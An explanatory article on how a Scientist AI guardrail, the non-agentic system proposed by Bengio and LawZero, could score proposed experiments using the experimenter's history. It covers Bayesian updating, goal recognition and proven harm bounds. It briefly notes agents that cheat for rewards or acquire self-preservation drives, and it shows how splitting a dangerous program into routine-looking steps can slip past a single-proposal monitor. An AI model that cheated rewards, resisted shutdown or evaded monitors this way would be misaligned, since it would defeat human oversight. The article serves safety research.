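# Estimating the harm of a proposed experiment from the experimenter's full history

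## How an AI guardrail scores a proposed experiment

An AI guardrail automatically checks an action before it happens. It estimates the probability that the action will lead to harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The action might be a command that an AI agent is about to execute, an answer that a chatbot is about to give, or an experiment that a laboratory has proposed. For experiments, the people who build the guardrail have to choose whether to base the estimate on the proposal alone or also on the history of the experimenter (a person, a laboratory or an AI agent), meaning every earlier proposal, refusal, run and result. Including the history requires more record-keeping and computing and makes very little difference for many proposals, but it matters when experiments come in series.

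Much of the theory behind such a guardrail comes from work on Scientist AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed this system, and LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation he founded in Montreal, is trying to build it.

### Scientist AI and its Predictor

The leading AI companies are building agents, systems that plan and pursue goals on their own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argued that the usual training methods can leave an agent with goals that nobody chose. A model that learns by imitating people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and a model that learns from rewards may cheat to get them. They proposed a non-agentic AI that explains observations and predicts events without pursuing any goals. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compared it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting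 like one. The 2025 paper proposed using it to help scientists (including with designing experiments), guard against unsafe AI agents, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

A component called the Predictor takes a statement and outputs the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the output is 0.05. Ordinary language models instead output probabilities for the next piece of text, so they can give a high probability to a false claim that people often repeat.

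To keep the two things apart, LawZero plans to sort the training data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, program outputs and proofs count as factual observations. Everything else counts as a communication act, which records that a source made a claim at a certain time and leaves open whether the claim is true. This is useful for judging experiments, because much of the evidence is what the experimenter wrote down. "Step A gave a harmless product" would be recorded as something the experimenter reported, and the Predictor would still have to estimate whether the product is harmless.

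### From proposal to verdict

Before the guardrail can work, people have to define harm as a statement that will turn out true or false, such as "somebody suffers a serious injury because of this work". This is the harm event, or H. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), which sets out the mathematics of Scientist AI, calls the choice of H an important and very difficult question and leaves it to the designers.

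For an experiment, the check would then run like this:

1. The experimenter submits a proposal. The scaffold, which is ordinary code that people can audit, turns the proposal into a query and attaches some context.
2. The Predictor returns two probabilities of H, one for the case where the experiment goes ahead and one for the case where it does not.
3. The scaffold compares the two, on the log-odds scale explained below. If going ahead raises the estimated harm by a set threshold or more, the scaffold blocks the experiment. Otherwise it lets the experiment through.

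Because the guardrail compares running the experiment with refusing it, harm that would happen anyway does not count against the proposal. Bengio and colleagues state that this comparison assumes refusing is the safe choice. If refusing carries its own risks, as halting a program of experiments halfway through could, the threshold needs a separate analysis.

In LawZero's toy example, a user asks whether doing X, Y and Z would yield a given amount of a dangerous product. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. The scaffold then has the Predictor estimate the chance that telling the user this would lead to harm, which comes out at 30%. That is far too high for such an outcome, so the user gets the output "noprediction" instead of a number. The guarded action here is releasing an answer, whereas for an experiment it is running the experiment. The July 2026 paper's description of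 the guardrail fits both cases, since it describes a check on candidate actions in general and counts releasing an answer as one of them.

### Prior, posterior and log-odds

The probability of a statement depends on the evidence. P(H | E) is the probability of statement H given evidence E. The probability of H before taking E into account is its prior, and the probability afterwards is its posterior.

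Suppose that a laboratory proposes step B, and that there are two theories of what step B will do. On the hazard theory, a by-product of the earlier step A makes step B dangerous, and running it leads to H with probability 30%. On the ordinary theory the by-product is inert and the probability of H is 0.1%. The hazard theory has a prior of 2%. The estimate of harm weights the prediction of each theory by the probability of the theory:

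0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%.

Now a measurement from step A arrives. The hazard theory gave this reading a 50% chance and the ordinary theory gave it 5%. By Bayes' rule, the posterior of the hazard theory is

(0.02 × 0.50) / (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17,

and the estimate of harm becomes 0.17 × 0.30 + 0.83 × 0.001 ≈ 0.052, or 5.2%. If the chance of H without step B is practically zero and the guardrail tolerates a rise of 1 percentage point, it allows step B before the measurement and blocks it afterwards. Step B itself is the same in both cases.

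The same update is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because independent pieces of evidence add on that scale. The prior of 2% is −3.89. The reading was ten times as likely on the hazard theory, so it adds ln 10, or 2.30, giving −1.59, which is 17% again. A second, equally strong independent reading would add another 2.30 and bring the hazard theory to 67%. Log-odds also spread out the small probabilities that matter most in safety work, so a rise from 0.1% to 1% is about as large on this scale as a rise from 10% to 53%.

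Real cases have far more than two theories, too many to weigh exactly, so the Predictor approximates the posterior. It can do this in one pass through a neural network or, more slowly, by averaging over a small set of possible explanations that a companion model, the Explainer, generates.

### Where the history comes in

In the example, a single measurement reversed the verdict. A real guardrail's estimate has three separate inputs, so whether it would get this right depends on which input contains the measurement.

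| Input | What it holds | When it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Measurements, proofs, and records of who claimed what | When developers train a new Predictor |
| Context | Whatever the scaffold sends along with the query | From query to query |
| Proposed action | The experiment under review | From proposal to proposal |

The Predictor's general scientific knowledge comes from its training data. Bengio and colleagues do not count those data as part of the context, because they already shape every probability the Predictor returns. They treat the action as an intervention, so the Predictor estimates what would follow if somebody carried it out. Supposing that step B takes place provides no evidence and should change only estimates about the future, whereas learning that a laboratory has run step B is evidence about that laboratory, its equipment and perhaps its aims.

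An experimenter's history can reach the Predictor only through its context. A result that the laboratory obtained last Tuesday is not in the training data, and LawZero's rules bar training a Predictor on the observed consequences of its own answers, though these can go into the dataset for a later Predictor. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries. So if the scaffold leaves Tuesday's result out of today's context, today's estimate will not account for it.

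### Two scores for one experiment

A guardrail can therefore compute two different numbers for the same experiment:

- The single-proposal score, P(H | proposal), is the probability of harm given the proposed experiment and nothing about who proposed it.
- The history-conditioned score, P(H | proposal, history), is the probability of harm given the proposed experiment and the experimenter's record so far.

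Both scores use the same training data. In the example above, if the reading from step A exists only in the laboratory's own records, the single-proposal score for step B is 0.7% and the history-conditioned score is 5.2%. A reading that was evidence against the hazard theory would have made the history-conditioned score the lower of the two. To keep the comparison simple, we assume throughout that there is one experimenter with one identity, and that all its records are under that identity.

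The single-proposal score can underestimate the harm of an experiment that is part of a program, a series of experiments that together produce some result or capability. Most science is done in series. *Embodied Science* (Zhuang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes discovery as a long loop of hypothesis, experiment, analysis and revision rather than a single act of inference. Suppose that steps A, B and C together lead to something dangerous, but each is also routine work with many harmless uses. Scored alone, each step gets a low number, which can be perfectly well calibrated, because P(H | step C) is an average over everyone who might propose step C. If one in a thousand of them has already completed A and B, and step C then leads to harm half the time, this adds only 0.05 percentage points to the score. For that one experimenter, the right figure is 50%. A better Predictor would not fix this,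 because the input doesn't include the fact that the experimenter has completed A and B.

### What the designers say about history

Bengio's launch post for LawZero describes a guardrail that judges one proposed action and rejects it if it is likely to cause harm. The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes a slightly wider input, in which the context typically includes the context of the query "and, optionally, a history of past deployment queries". Because the history is optional, scoring an experiment with or without it would fit the design. A list of past queries also contains much less than an experimenter's full history. It could show that someone had asked about steps A and B, but not necessarily whether anyone ran them or what the results were.

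LawZero promised more when it announced the paper. In the announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), Iulian Serban, LawZero's senior director of research and development, said that Scientist AI would analyse the "actions, responses and history of other AI systems", evaluate more accurately whether their behaviour may cause harm, and block it if so. His statement is about AI agents rather than human experimenters, and the announcement does not specify which records the system would use or how far back they would go.

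The formal safety argument does not cover an experimenter who splits a dangerous program into innocent-looking steps. Bengio and colleagues proved, under stated assumptions, a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose guarded answers would add more than an agreed amount of risk. Their concern is a Predictor with hidden goals, and they set aside deliberate misuse by people, adversarial queries, and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They do recognise that many releases that are acceptable one by one could add up to a larger effect, and that whoever deploys the system has to check, or assume, that the total stays within bounds.

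### How much of Scientist AI exists

At the end of 2026, Scientist AI is a well-funded research program with a mathematical framework, but LawZero has not yet shown a working product. Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027 and to use the system first as a guardrail. LawZero's research page lists papers and describes what the organisation expects Scientist AI to do.

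LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero (2026). Soltys (2026) added in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money would help pay for a Berlin office and a partnership on Canadian computing infrastructure.

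The July 2026 paper gives requirements for sorting the training data into observations and communication acts, but it has no finished algorithm and leaves empirical tests of that step to future work. LawZero also can't convert an existing chatbot into the Predictor, because the design rules out starting from a pre-trained language model. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning such a model on sorted data as an experiment, to see whether this makes it safer and more accurate. For now, measurements of what an experimenter's history adds to a guardrail have to come from monitors built on other models.

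## What an experimenter's history changes in the estimate

Because a single-proposal score averages over everyone who might make the proposal, it does not assume that the experimenter has never done anything before. Write a for the proposed experiment and h for one possible history. Then

P(H | a) = Σ P(h | a) × P(H | a, h),

where the sum runs over all possible histories. P(H | a, h) is the history-conditioned score for history h, and P(h | a) is the share of people proposing a who have that history.

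In another version of the example with steps A, B and C, harm H requires all three steps, and one in 10,000 of the experimenters who propose step C has already completed A and B. Running step C gives a probability of H of 0.5 for that experimenter and zero for the other 9,999. The single-proposal score is 0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.9999 × 0 = 0.00005 for all 10,000, so any threshold either allows every experiment, including the dangerous one, or blocks them all. The history-conditioned score is 0.5 for the one experimenter and 0 for the rest, so any threshold between those values blocks only the dangerous experiment.

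The weights in the sum are P(h | a) rather than P(h) because submitting a proposal is evidence of the experimenter's history. If, for example, only one laboratory in a million has completed steps A and B, but such laboratories are 100 times as likely as others to propose step C, then about one in 10,000 of the laboratories that propose step C have completed A and B. The scaffold should therefore include in the context that somebody has asked to run step C. If the query only supposes that step C takes place, Scientist AI treats this as an intervention and not as evidence, so the Predictor would use the one-in-a-million figure and return a score 100 times too low.

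The identity also gives a check on any monitor that reads histories. The history-conditioned scores, averaged over everyone who proposes step C, must equal the single-proposal score. If adding history raises the average, at least one of the two sets of scores is miscalibrated.

### Why the better-informed score is the better guide

Both numbers in the example are correct given the evidence each uses, so why should a guardrail prefer the second? The logician Janina Hosiasson asked the general version of this question in 1931. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells her example of a face-down playing card. The probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. Then somebody notices a mark on its back, and only 1/5 of the marked cards are court cards. Both figures are correct, but people would rather base a bet on the second.

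The statistician I. J. Good gave a proof in 1967 that they are right to. Somebody who always picks the act with the highest expected utility never expects to lose by making a free observation first, and expects to gain if some result would change the choice. As Torsell explains, Good counted looking up a record that one already has as an observation of this kind. The proof rests on a simple inequality:

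Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

Here j is the act, k is the result of the observation, and f is the expected utility of the act given that result, multiplied by the result's probability. Picking the best act for each result does at least as well as picking one act for all of them.

A guardrail's acts are allowing and blocking, and the results are the possible histories. Suppose an experiment is worth 1, harm subtracts 10,000, and blocking is worth 0. Without the history, allowing step C has an expected value of 1 − 0.00005 × 10,000 = 0.5, so the guardrail allows it for everybody. With the history, it blocks one experimenter and allows the other 9,999, for an average value of 0.9999. If harm subtracts 100,000 instead, the guardrail has to block everybody without the history and gets 0, but still gets 0.9999 with it.

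The theorem applies only when reading the history takes almost no resources, which isn't true of a very long record. The guardrail also has to update its probabilities correctly, and language models often don't.

### Three unknowns

A history changes the estimate by changing the probabilities of three other things:

- the state of the laboratory (s), meaning the materials, equipment, data and know-how that it now has,
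- the purpose of the series (g, for goal), and
- the theory of how the world works (t).

The history-conditioned score is a sum over all combinations of them:

P(H | a, h) = Σ P(s, g, t | a, h) × P(H | a, s, g, t).

This assumes that s, g and t capture everything in the history that bears on harm. The purpose appears in the last factor because harm often depends on what the experimenter does with the result. The first factor is a joint probability because one entry in the record can affect more than one unknown. For example, an unexpected product from step A changes what is on the laboratory's shelf and which theories are plausible.

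In the example with steps A, B and C, the figure of 0.5 depends entirely on the state, meaning what the laboratory has made, so nobody has to guess why it was made. This part of the history is especially important in physical work. Zhuang and colleagues point out that an experiment permanently alters materials and instruments and, unlike a failed computation, cannot be rolled back. They recommend guard models that judge a plan in light of its history and estimate whether a sequence of individually permissible actions is together approaching an unsafe regime. Their paper is a perspective and does not test such a model.

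Estimating the state takes more than counting past experiments, because a laboratory may have used up the product of step A, or the step may have failed. A refused step produces no material, but the proposal is still evidence about purpose. The state also includes knowledge, which doesn't get used up as material does.

### What the results teach

In the earlier example of a hazardous by-product, one reading raised the probability of the hazard theory from 2% to 17%, and the estimated harm from 0.7% to 5.2%. In Scientist AI, a theory is a causal model that gives every variable an equation in terms of its causes and some random noise. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting with a prior that favours models with shorter descriptions, then reweighting them using the data. They expect several theories to stay competitive because data and computing power are limited.

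That update assumed that the experimenter reported the reading correctly. Suppose instead that 20% of such reports are wrong, in either direction. Under the hazard theory, the chance of this report is still 0.5. Under the ordinary theory, it rises from 0.05 to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23. The report is then about twice as likely under the hazard theory as under the ordinary one, rather than ten times as likely. The probability of the hazard theory rises from 2% to about 4%, and the estimated harm becomes 1.4%.

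A laboratory's findings are relevant to other laboratories too, unlike the materials it has in stock. For example, if the by-product of step A is dangerous, it is dangerous for everyone who follows step A with step B.

### What the series suggests about its purpose

Bengio and colleagues class intentions, along with thoughts and beliefs, as unobservable variables, for which one can generally only infer a probability. The probability that an experimenter's purpose is harmful depends on a base rate and a likelihood ratio. The base rate is the share of experimenters who are pursuing a harmful program, and it is the starting estimate before considering what this experimenter has done. The likelihood ratio of an experiment is the probability that someone with a harmful program would run it, divided by the probability that someone with a legitimate program would.

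Suppose one program in 10,000 is harmful, and each experiment in the series is five times as likely in a harmful program as in a legitimate one. If the experiments are independent pieces of evidence, their likelihood ratios multiply. After four experiments the combined ratio is 5⁴ = 625. The prior odds are 1 to 9,999, so the posterior odds are 625 to 9,999, a probability of about 6%. After six experiments the ratio is 15,625 and the probability is 61%. In natural log-odds, the estimate starts at −9.21 and each experiment adds 1.61.

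| Experiments so far | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 10,000 | Base rate 1 in 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 0.25% | 0.0025% |
| 4 | 38% | 6% | 0.06% |
| 6 | 94% | 61% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 98% | 28% |

A large likelihood ratio can still leave a low posterior probability of harm. If four experiments are together 625 times as likely in a harmful program as in a harmless one, but only one experimenter in 10,000 runs a harmful program, then 94% of the experimenters with that record are innocent. The base rate is probably the number we have the least data on, because harmful programs are rare and the people running them don't disclose them.

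Facts about the person, such as employer or nationality, can sharpen the base rate, but people may decide that the guardrail should not use every fact it could. *The Principle of Total Evidence* (Schurz, 2024) discusses an apparent conflict between using all one's evidence and avoiding discrimination, which requires, for example, keeping a job applicant's sex out of the relevant evidence. This objection applies less to a record of experiments than to a personal profile, because the record contains what the person did.

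The likelihood ratio can also be hard to estimate because it depends on which legitimate programs the guardrail compares against. If a common legitimate program needs the same experiments, the ratio is close to 1, and even a long series provides little evidence of purpose. This problem gets worse when programs share their early steps.

### Experiments that are not independent

Multiplying the ratios was valid only under the assumption that the experiments are independent, which real series usually violate. If steps A and B both come from one standard protocol, nearly everyone who runs A goes on to run B, whatever their purpose, so B adds almost nothing to the estimate. The correct ratio for each experiment is how much more likely it is in a harmful program than in a harmless one, *given the experiments before it*.

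*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines many indicators of consciousness in AI systems, has the same difficulty. It cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two different newspapers that relied on one wire report would give him somewhat more evidence, but still less than two independent reports.

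There is a formula for how much less. As Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, recount, k sources whose errors are normally distributed, with equal variance and a correlation of ρ between each pair, are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Experiments are not sources with normal errors, so this is only a rough guide here, but the effect is large. With a correlation of 0.2, six experiments are worth three, and the posterior for a harmful purpose is 1.2% instead of 61%. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth 1.7 and the posterior is below 0.2%. A guardrail that treats correlated experiments as independent would accuse a lot of people who had merely followed a protocol.

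Shao and colleagues also tested whether language models make this mistake. Each of their 2,976 test cases had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that gave three reports each, with every report being right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how strongly the reports from one source depended on each other, so the correct answer could be calculated. At a moderate correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports were worth 1.70 independent ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them almost exactly that weight, but Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, treated them as worth 2.64. When the three reports were pure copies, and so worth only one, Haiku treated them as worth 2.9.

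Instructing the model to count each source once helped Haiku when the reports were strongly dependent and hurt it when they were not. The instruction made Opus and Sol worse on independent reports, because they followed it and discarded good evidence. This suggests that a guardrail should tell a strong model how the experiments depend on one another, for instance that four of them belong to one protocol, instead of giving it a blanket rule. The test was also easier than the real task, since the guardrail won't be given an exact correlation between a laboratory's experiments.

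### When history lowers the estimate

The history-conditioned scores average out to the single-proposal score, so if some histories raise the estimate, others must lower it. In the example with steps A, B and C, the estimate falls from 0.00005 to zero for 9,999 of 10,000 experimenters. An experiment that is five times as likely in a legitimate program as in a harmful one cancels the effect of an experiment with the opposite ratio. If step A had not given the worrying reading, the probability of the hazard theory would have dropped from 2% to 1.1%, and the estimated harm of step B from 0.7% to 0.4%.

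A calculation with all three unknowns shows how they interact. Suppose that step C can cause harm only if the laboratory has a usable product from A and B, and only if a certain theory is true. If both conditions hold, the probability of harm is 90% for an experimenter with a harmful purpose and 1%, from accidents, for anybody else. The records make it 95% likely that the usable product exists and 60% likely that the theory is true. Treating the unknowns as independent, and writing p for the probability of a harmful purpose, the estimate is

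0.95 × 0.60 × [0.90p + 0.01(1 − p)].

With p at the base rate of one in 10,000, the estimate for step C is 0.6%, nearly all of it from accidents. It rises to 3.6% with p at 6%, and to 32% with p at 61%. If the records show that the laboratory has almost certainly thrown the product away, leaving a 2% chance of a usable product, the estimate falls to 0.7% even with p at 61%, at least until somebody repeats the earlier steps. A guardrail that tracked only suspicion would not account for this drop, or for the accident risk from a laboratory with good intentions.

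### Inferring a goal from a sequence of actions

So far the likelihood ratio of 5 has been an assumption. Plan recognition, the branch of AI research on inferring an agent's goal from its actions, offers a way to calculate it. Probabilistic methods for plan recognition go back more than 30 years, according to *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026), which extends them to tasks that break down into subtasks.

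The influential formulation dates from 2010. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, start from Bayes' rule: the probability of goal G given the observed actions O is proportional to P(O | G) × P(G). To get P(O | G), they run a planner, a program that finds a cheap sequence of actions to reach a goal, twice for each goal. One run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in order. The other finds the cheapest plan that does not. Call the first cost minus the second Δ. Then

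P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)),

where β is a positive constant that sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. If the observed actions are a costly detour on the way to G, Δ is large and they count against G. If there is no way to reach G without them, Δ is minus infinity and P(O | G) is 1.

We can apply this to step B, with β = 1 and Δ equal to the number of extra experiments the step requires. A harmful program needs step B, so the likelihood of step B under that program is 1. A legitimate program can include step B only by running one more experiment than it needs, so Δ is 1 and the likelihood is 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3.7. It rises to 8.4 if including step B takes two extra experiments, and falls to 1 if the legitimate program also needs step B.

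In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent crosses a grid towards one of six destinations without taking the shortest path. For the first three steps, three destinations are tied as the most likely, and after step 7 two are. Neither group includes the true destination, which is the single most likely one after step 11. A guardrail that settled on a purpose halfway through would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

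The method was also tested on six kinds of problem, with all goals treated as equally likely at the start. On a computer-intrusion problem with 15 possible goals, the method with an optimal planner narrowed the goals to 1.8 on average after 10% of the actions, and identified the right one every time after half of them. On a word-building puzzle with 20 goals, 10% of the actions left six goals tied. The optimal planner took around 20 to 35 minutes per problem on that puzzle, while a faster, cruder planner took under a minute but often missed the true goal.

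Laboratory work breaks the method's assumptions that actions have certain effects, that the observer knows the full starting state, and that someone has listed the possible goals in advance. The method also counts only the optimal plan for each goal. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one contains the observed actions, the method gives those actions a probability of one half when it should be about a quarter.

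### Language models as goal recognisers

A language model could in principle infer an experimenter's likely purpose from the record without a hand-written description of the resources each laboratory action takes. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, using standard planning problems with an average of about 14 candidate goals. They showed each model between 10% and 100% of the actions and asked for a probability for every goal. They compared the models with a conventional program that counts how many of the necessary steps towards each goal have already happened.

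| Recogniser | Accuracy with 10% of actions | Accuracy with all actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional program | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |

An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those the model ranked joint first, which makes accuracy look better than it was when the model had seen few actions. With 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS-20B ranked about five goals joint first per problem, compared with 1.3 for the conventional program. GPT-4o is the worrying case for a guardrail that uses the experimenter's history, because ten times as much evidence made practically no difference to its accuracy. A monitor with this weakness could read the whole history and still give much the same score as if it had seen only the current proposal. Gusmão and colleagues also found that the models were overconfident when they had seen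 few actions. Stronger models have come out since and may well do better.

The benchmark has no equivalent of a goal that only one person in 10,000 pursues, and there is some reason to expect models to handle such goals badly. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much weight models give their own initial answer when outside evidence arrives. Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1 on the prior log-odds. Every weight they measured across twelve models was below 1, and on arithmetic problems the weights ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. The weights may differ for base rates of harmful purpose, but with a weight of 0.65 on a prior of one in 10,000, the four experiments that should give a posterior of 6% would give 61%.

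Other evidence points to the opposite error. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models update more consistently with Bayes' rule, but that all the models it tested updated too little in response to evidence. A model that underweights both the base rate and the evidence could give an estimate that is too high or too low, depending on the case.

A sensible response is to have the model estimate only how likely each action would be under each goal, and to leave the arithmetic to ordinary code, which combines these likelihoods with a base rate that people have chosen and can inspect. Several recent systems divide the work in roughly this way. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), one method has a language model play the user under each candidate goal and feeds the resulting likelihoods into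 Bayesian updates. It also adds and drops candidate goals as it runs, so nobody has to list them all at the start. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) has a model write small programs that might describe an agent's behaviour, then reweights them by how well they predict the agent's past actions. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) leaves more to the model, which predicts a person's actions under each goal and also judges how well the predictions match what the person did.

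None of these systems deals with laboratory experiments, where the likelihoods would have to be quite accurate because small errors compound. If the true likelihood ratio for each experiment is 4 and the model's estimates imply 5, then after six experiments the guardrail puts the probability of a harmful purpose at 61% when it should be 29%.

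## Bayesian bounds on harm when observations arrive in sequence

The estimates so far have been averages over theories, and an average can be far too low when the true theory is unlikely. In the example of step B, the hazard theory starts with a probability of 2% and the average estimate of harm starts at 0.7%, but if the hazard theory is true, the probability of harm is 30%. Because the true theory is unknown, a guardrail can instead use the highest estimate of harm from any theory that is still plausible. Under certain conditions, this estimate is an upper limit on the true probability of harm.

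Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out those conditions in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which appeared in the proceedings of a 2025 conference on uncertainty in AI. The paper assumes a Bayesian oracle, a system that can supply the posterior probability of every theory and the probability of harm under each. Nobody has built one, so the results are theorems and a small simulation.

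### The most cautious plausible theory

The paper uses the example of a committee of wise people who each have a different theory. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one unknown member is right. Averaging their estimates of harm amounts to taking a vote, which goes wrong if the member who is right is in the minority. Acting on the most worried member's estimate is safe, because the correct estimate can't be higher than the highest one.

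Theories are not equally plausible, and a guardrail that blocked an experiment whenever any conceivable theory predicted harm would block everything. So the guardrail needs a rule for how improbable a theory must become before it is excluded. The right rule depends on how the data arrive.

### When observations are independent

Suppose first that every observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, as when many laboratories repeat the same measurement. Suppose also that the set of theories is countable, that no two theories make identical predictions, and that the true one has a prior above zero. Then the posterior of the true theory tends to 1, so from some point on it remains the most probable theory.

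Proposition 3.3 of the paper bounds the probability that the proposed experiment causes harm. The bound uses the theory with the largest product of two numbers, its posterior and the probability of harm it gives for the experiment. Once the true theory has the highest posterior and keeps it, the chosen theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability. This is because a theory with a lower posterior than the true theory can have a larger product only if it gives a higher probability of harm.

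For step B, the products are 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006 for the hazard theory and 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001 for the ordinary theory. The hazard theory has the larger product, so the rule selects it and returns 30%, even though the odds against that theory are 49 to 1.

The proposition holds only "from some point on" and doesn't specify how many observations that takes. If the hazard theory is true, each independent reading adds 0.83 to its log-odds on average, so it becomes the most probable theory after five or six readings on average. But nobody can tell from the data that this point has passed, because that would require knowing which theory is true.

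### Why an experimenter's history is a sequence

Experiments in a laboratory's record depend on earlier ones. The team runs step B because step A gave a promising result, drops a line of work after two failures, and uses the product of one step as the material for the next. Reordering independent measurements leaves the posterior unchanged, but reordering a laboratory's experiments loses information, because running A before B can have quite different results from running B before A.

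For data of this kind, Bengio and colleagues let a theory assign probabilities to whole sequences, so that the probability of the next entry can depend on everything before it. In their example of an agent acting in an environment, a theory covers both how the agent picks its actions and how the environment responds. A theory of a laboratory would have to include all three unknowns from the previous section: the state of the laboratory, the purpose of the series and how the world works.

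With sequential data, the posterior is no longer guaranteed to converge on the true theory. If the team never runs an experiment for which the hazard theory and the ordinary theory make different predictions, the hazard theory's probability will still be exactly 2% after a thousand more entries. Bengio made a related point in a February 2024 blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. Even infinite observational data can fit several causal models if the data do not cover every possible intervention.

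### How far the true theory can fall

Proposition 4.2 still limits how far the posterior of the true theory can fall. For any failure probability δ, such as 0.05, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the posterior never falls below δ times the prior, however long the sequence becomes. The result builds on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which studied systems that learn by imitating a person.

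The proof tracks the inverse of the true theory's posterior, 1 / P(truth | history), which rises when the evidence is misleading. Suppose the hazard theory is true and has a prior of 0.02, so the inverse starts at 50. Step A has a 50% chance of producing the worrying reading, which would raise the posterior to 0.169 and lower the inverse to 5.9. Otherwise the reading is clean, the posterior falls to 0.0106, and the inverse rises to 94.1. The expected inverse after step A is the average of 5.9 and 94.1, which is still 50.

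A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average. Jean Ville's 1939 inequality implies that if such a quantity is never negative, the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If a share had a better than 1-in-20 chance of rising twentyfold at some point, somebody could buy it, sell it if it reached that price, and make money on average, which is impossible if the price never rises on average. The inverse of the truth's posterior rises twentyfold when the posterior falls to a twentieth of its prior, so the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 20, which is the proposition with δ = 0.05.

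A guardrail checks the same growing record repeatedly, so it matters that the 5% limit on the probability of failure covers the entire sequence. The limit is the same for a program of 500 experiments as for a program of five. But it applies to each history separately, so if a guardrail follows 1,000 laboratories, the theorem allows the bound to fail at some point for about 50 of them.

No general theorem could do much better. The paper constructs two theories that differ only in the probability of a particular first observation, which is δ under the true theory and 1 under its rival. If that observation occurs, the true theory's posterior drops to roughly δ times its prior and never recovers, because the two theories make the same predictions from then on. A laboratory would be in this position after one misleading result from an experiment that nobody can repeat.

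### The set of credible theories

Proposition 4.3 uses this to give a first bound on harm, but the bound is nearly useless. It is the largest product of posterior and probability of harm, as before, divided by δ times the prior of the truth. If that prior is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the largest product is multiplied by 2,000. For step B this gives a bound of 12, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

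The better bound comes from keeping a set of credible theories. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior, and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a certain fraction of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. This fraction is the credibility cutoff. (The paper's symbol for it is α, which the July 2026 paper on Scientist AI uses for the step threshold.) Proposition 4.5 then says that if

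credibility cutoff < δ × P(truth),

where P(truth) is the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every proposed experiment a,

P(H | a, history, truth) ≤ the largest P(H | a, history, i) among the credible theories i.

For the same prior of 0.01 and failure probability of 0.05, the posterior of the truth never falls below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, with 95% probability. The combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, so a cutoff below 0.0005 keeps the truth in the set. The highest estimate in the set is then at least the true probability of harm. The set is also finite. If the leading theory has a posterior of 50% and the cutoff is just under 0.0005, the set contains at most about 1,400 theories.

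The following table applies the rules to step B as clean readings come in. It assumes that the readings are independent and that the hazard theory and the ordinary theory are the only candidates.

| Clean readings | Probability of hazard theory | Average over theories | Proposition 3.3 | Proposition 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.70% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.56% | 0.27% | 30% | 30% |
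| 3 | 0.30% | 0.19% | 0.1% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.1% | 30% |
| 6 | 0.04% | 0.11% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With a step threshold of 1 percentage point, an averaging guardrail allows step B from the start. The rule for independent data allows it after three clean readings, and the credible-set rule after six. If the hazard theory is true, the chance of six clean readings in a row is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. This is within the theorem's limit of 0.0005 / 0.02, or 2.5%, for a theory with a prior of 2%.

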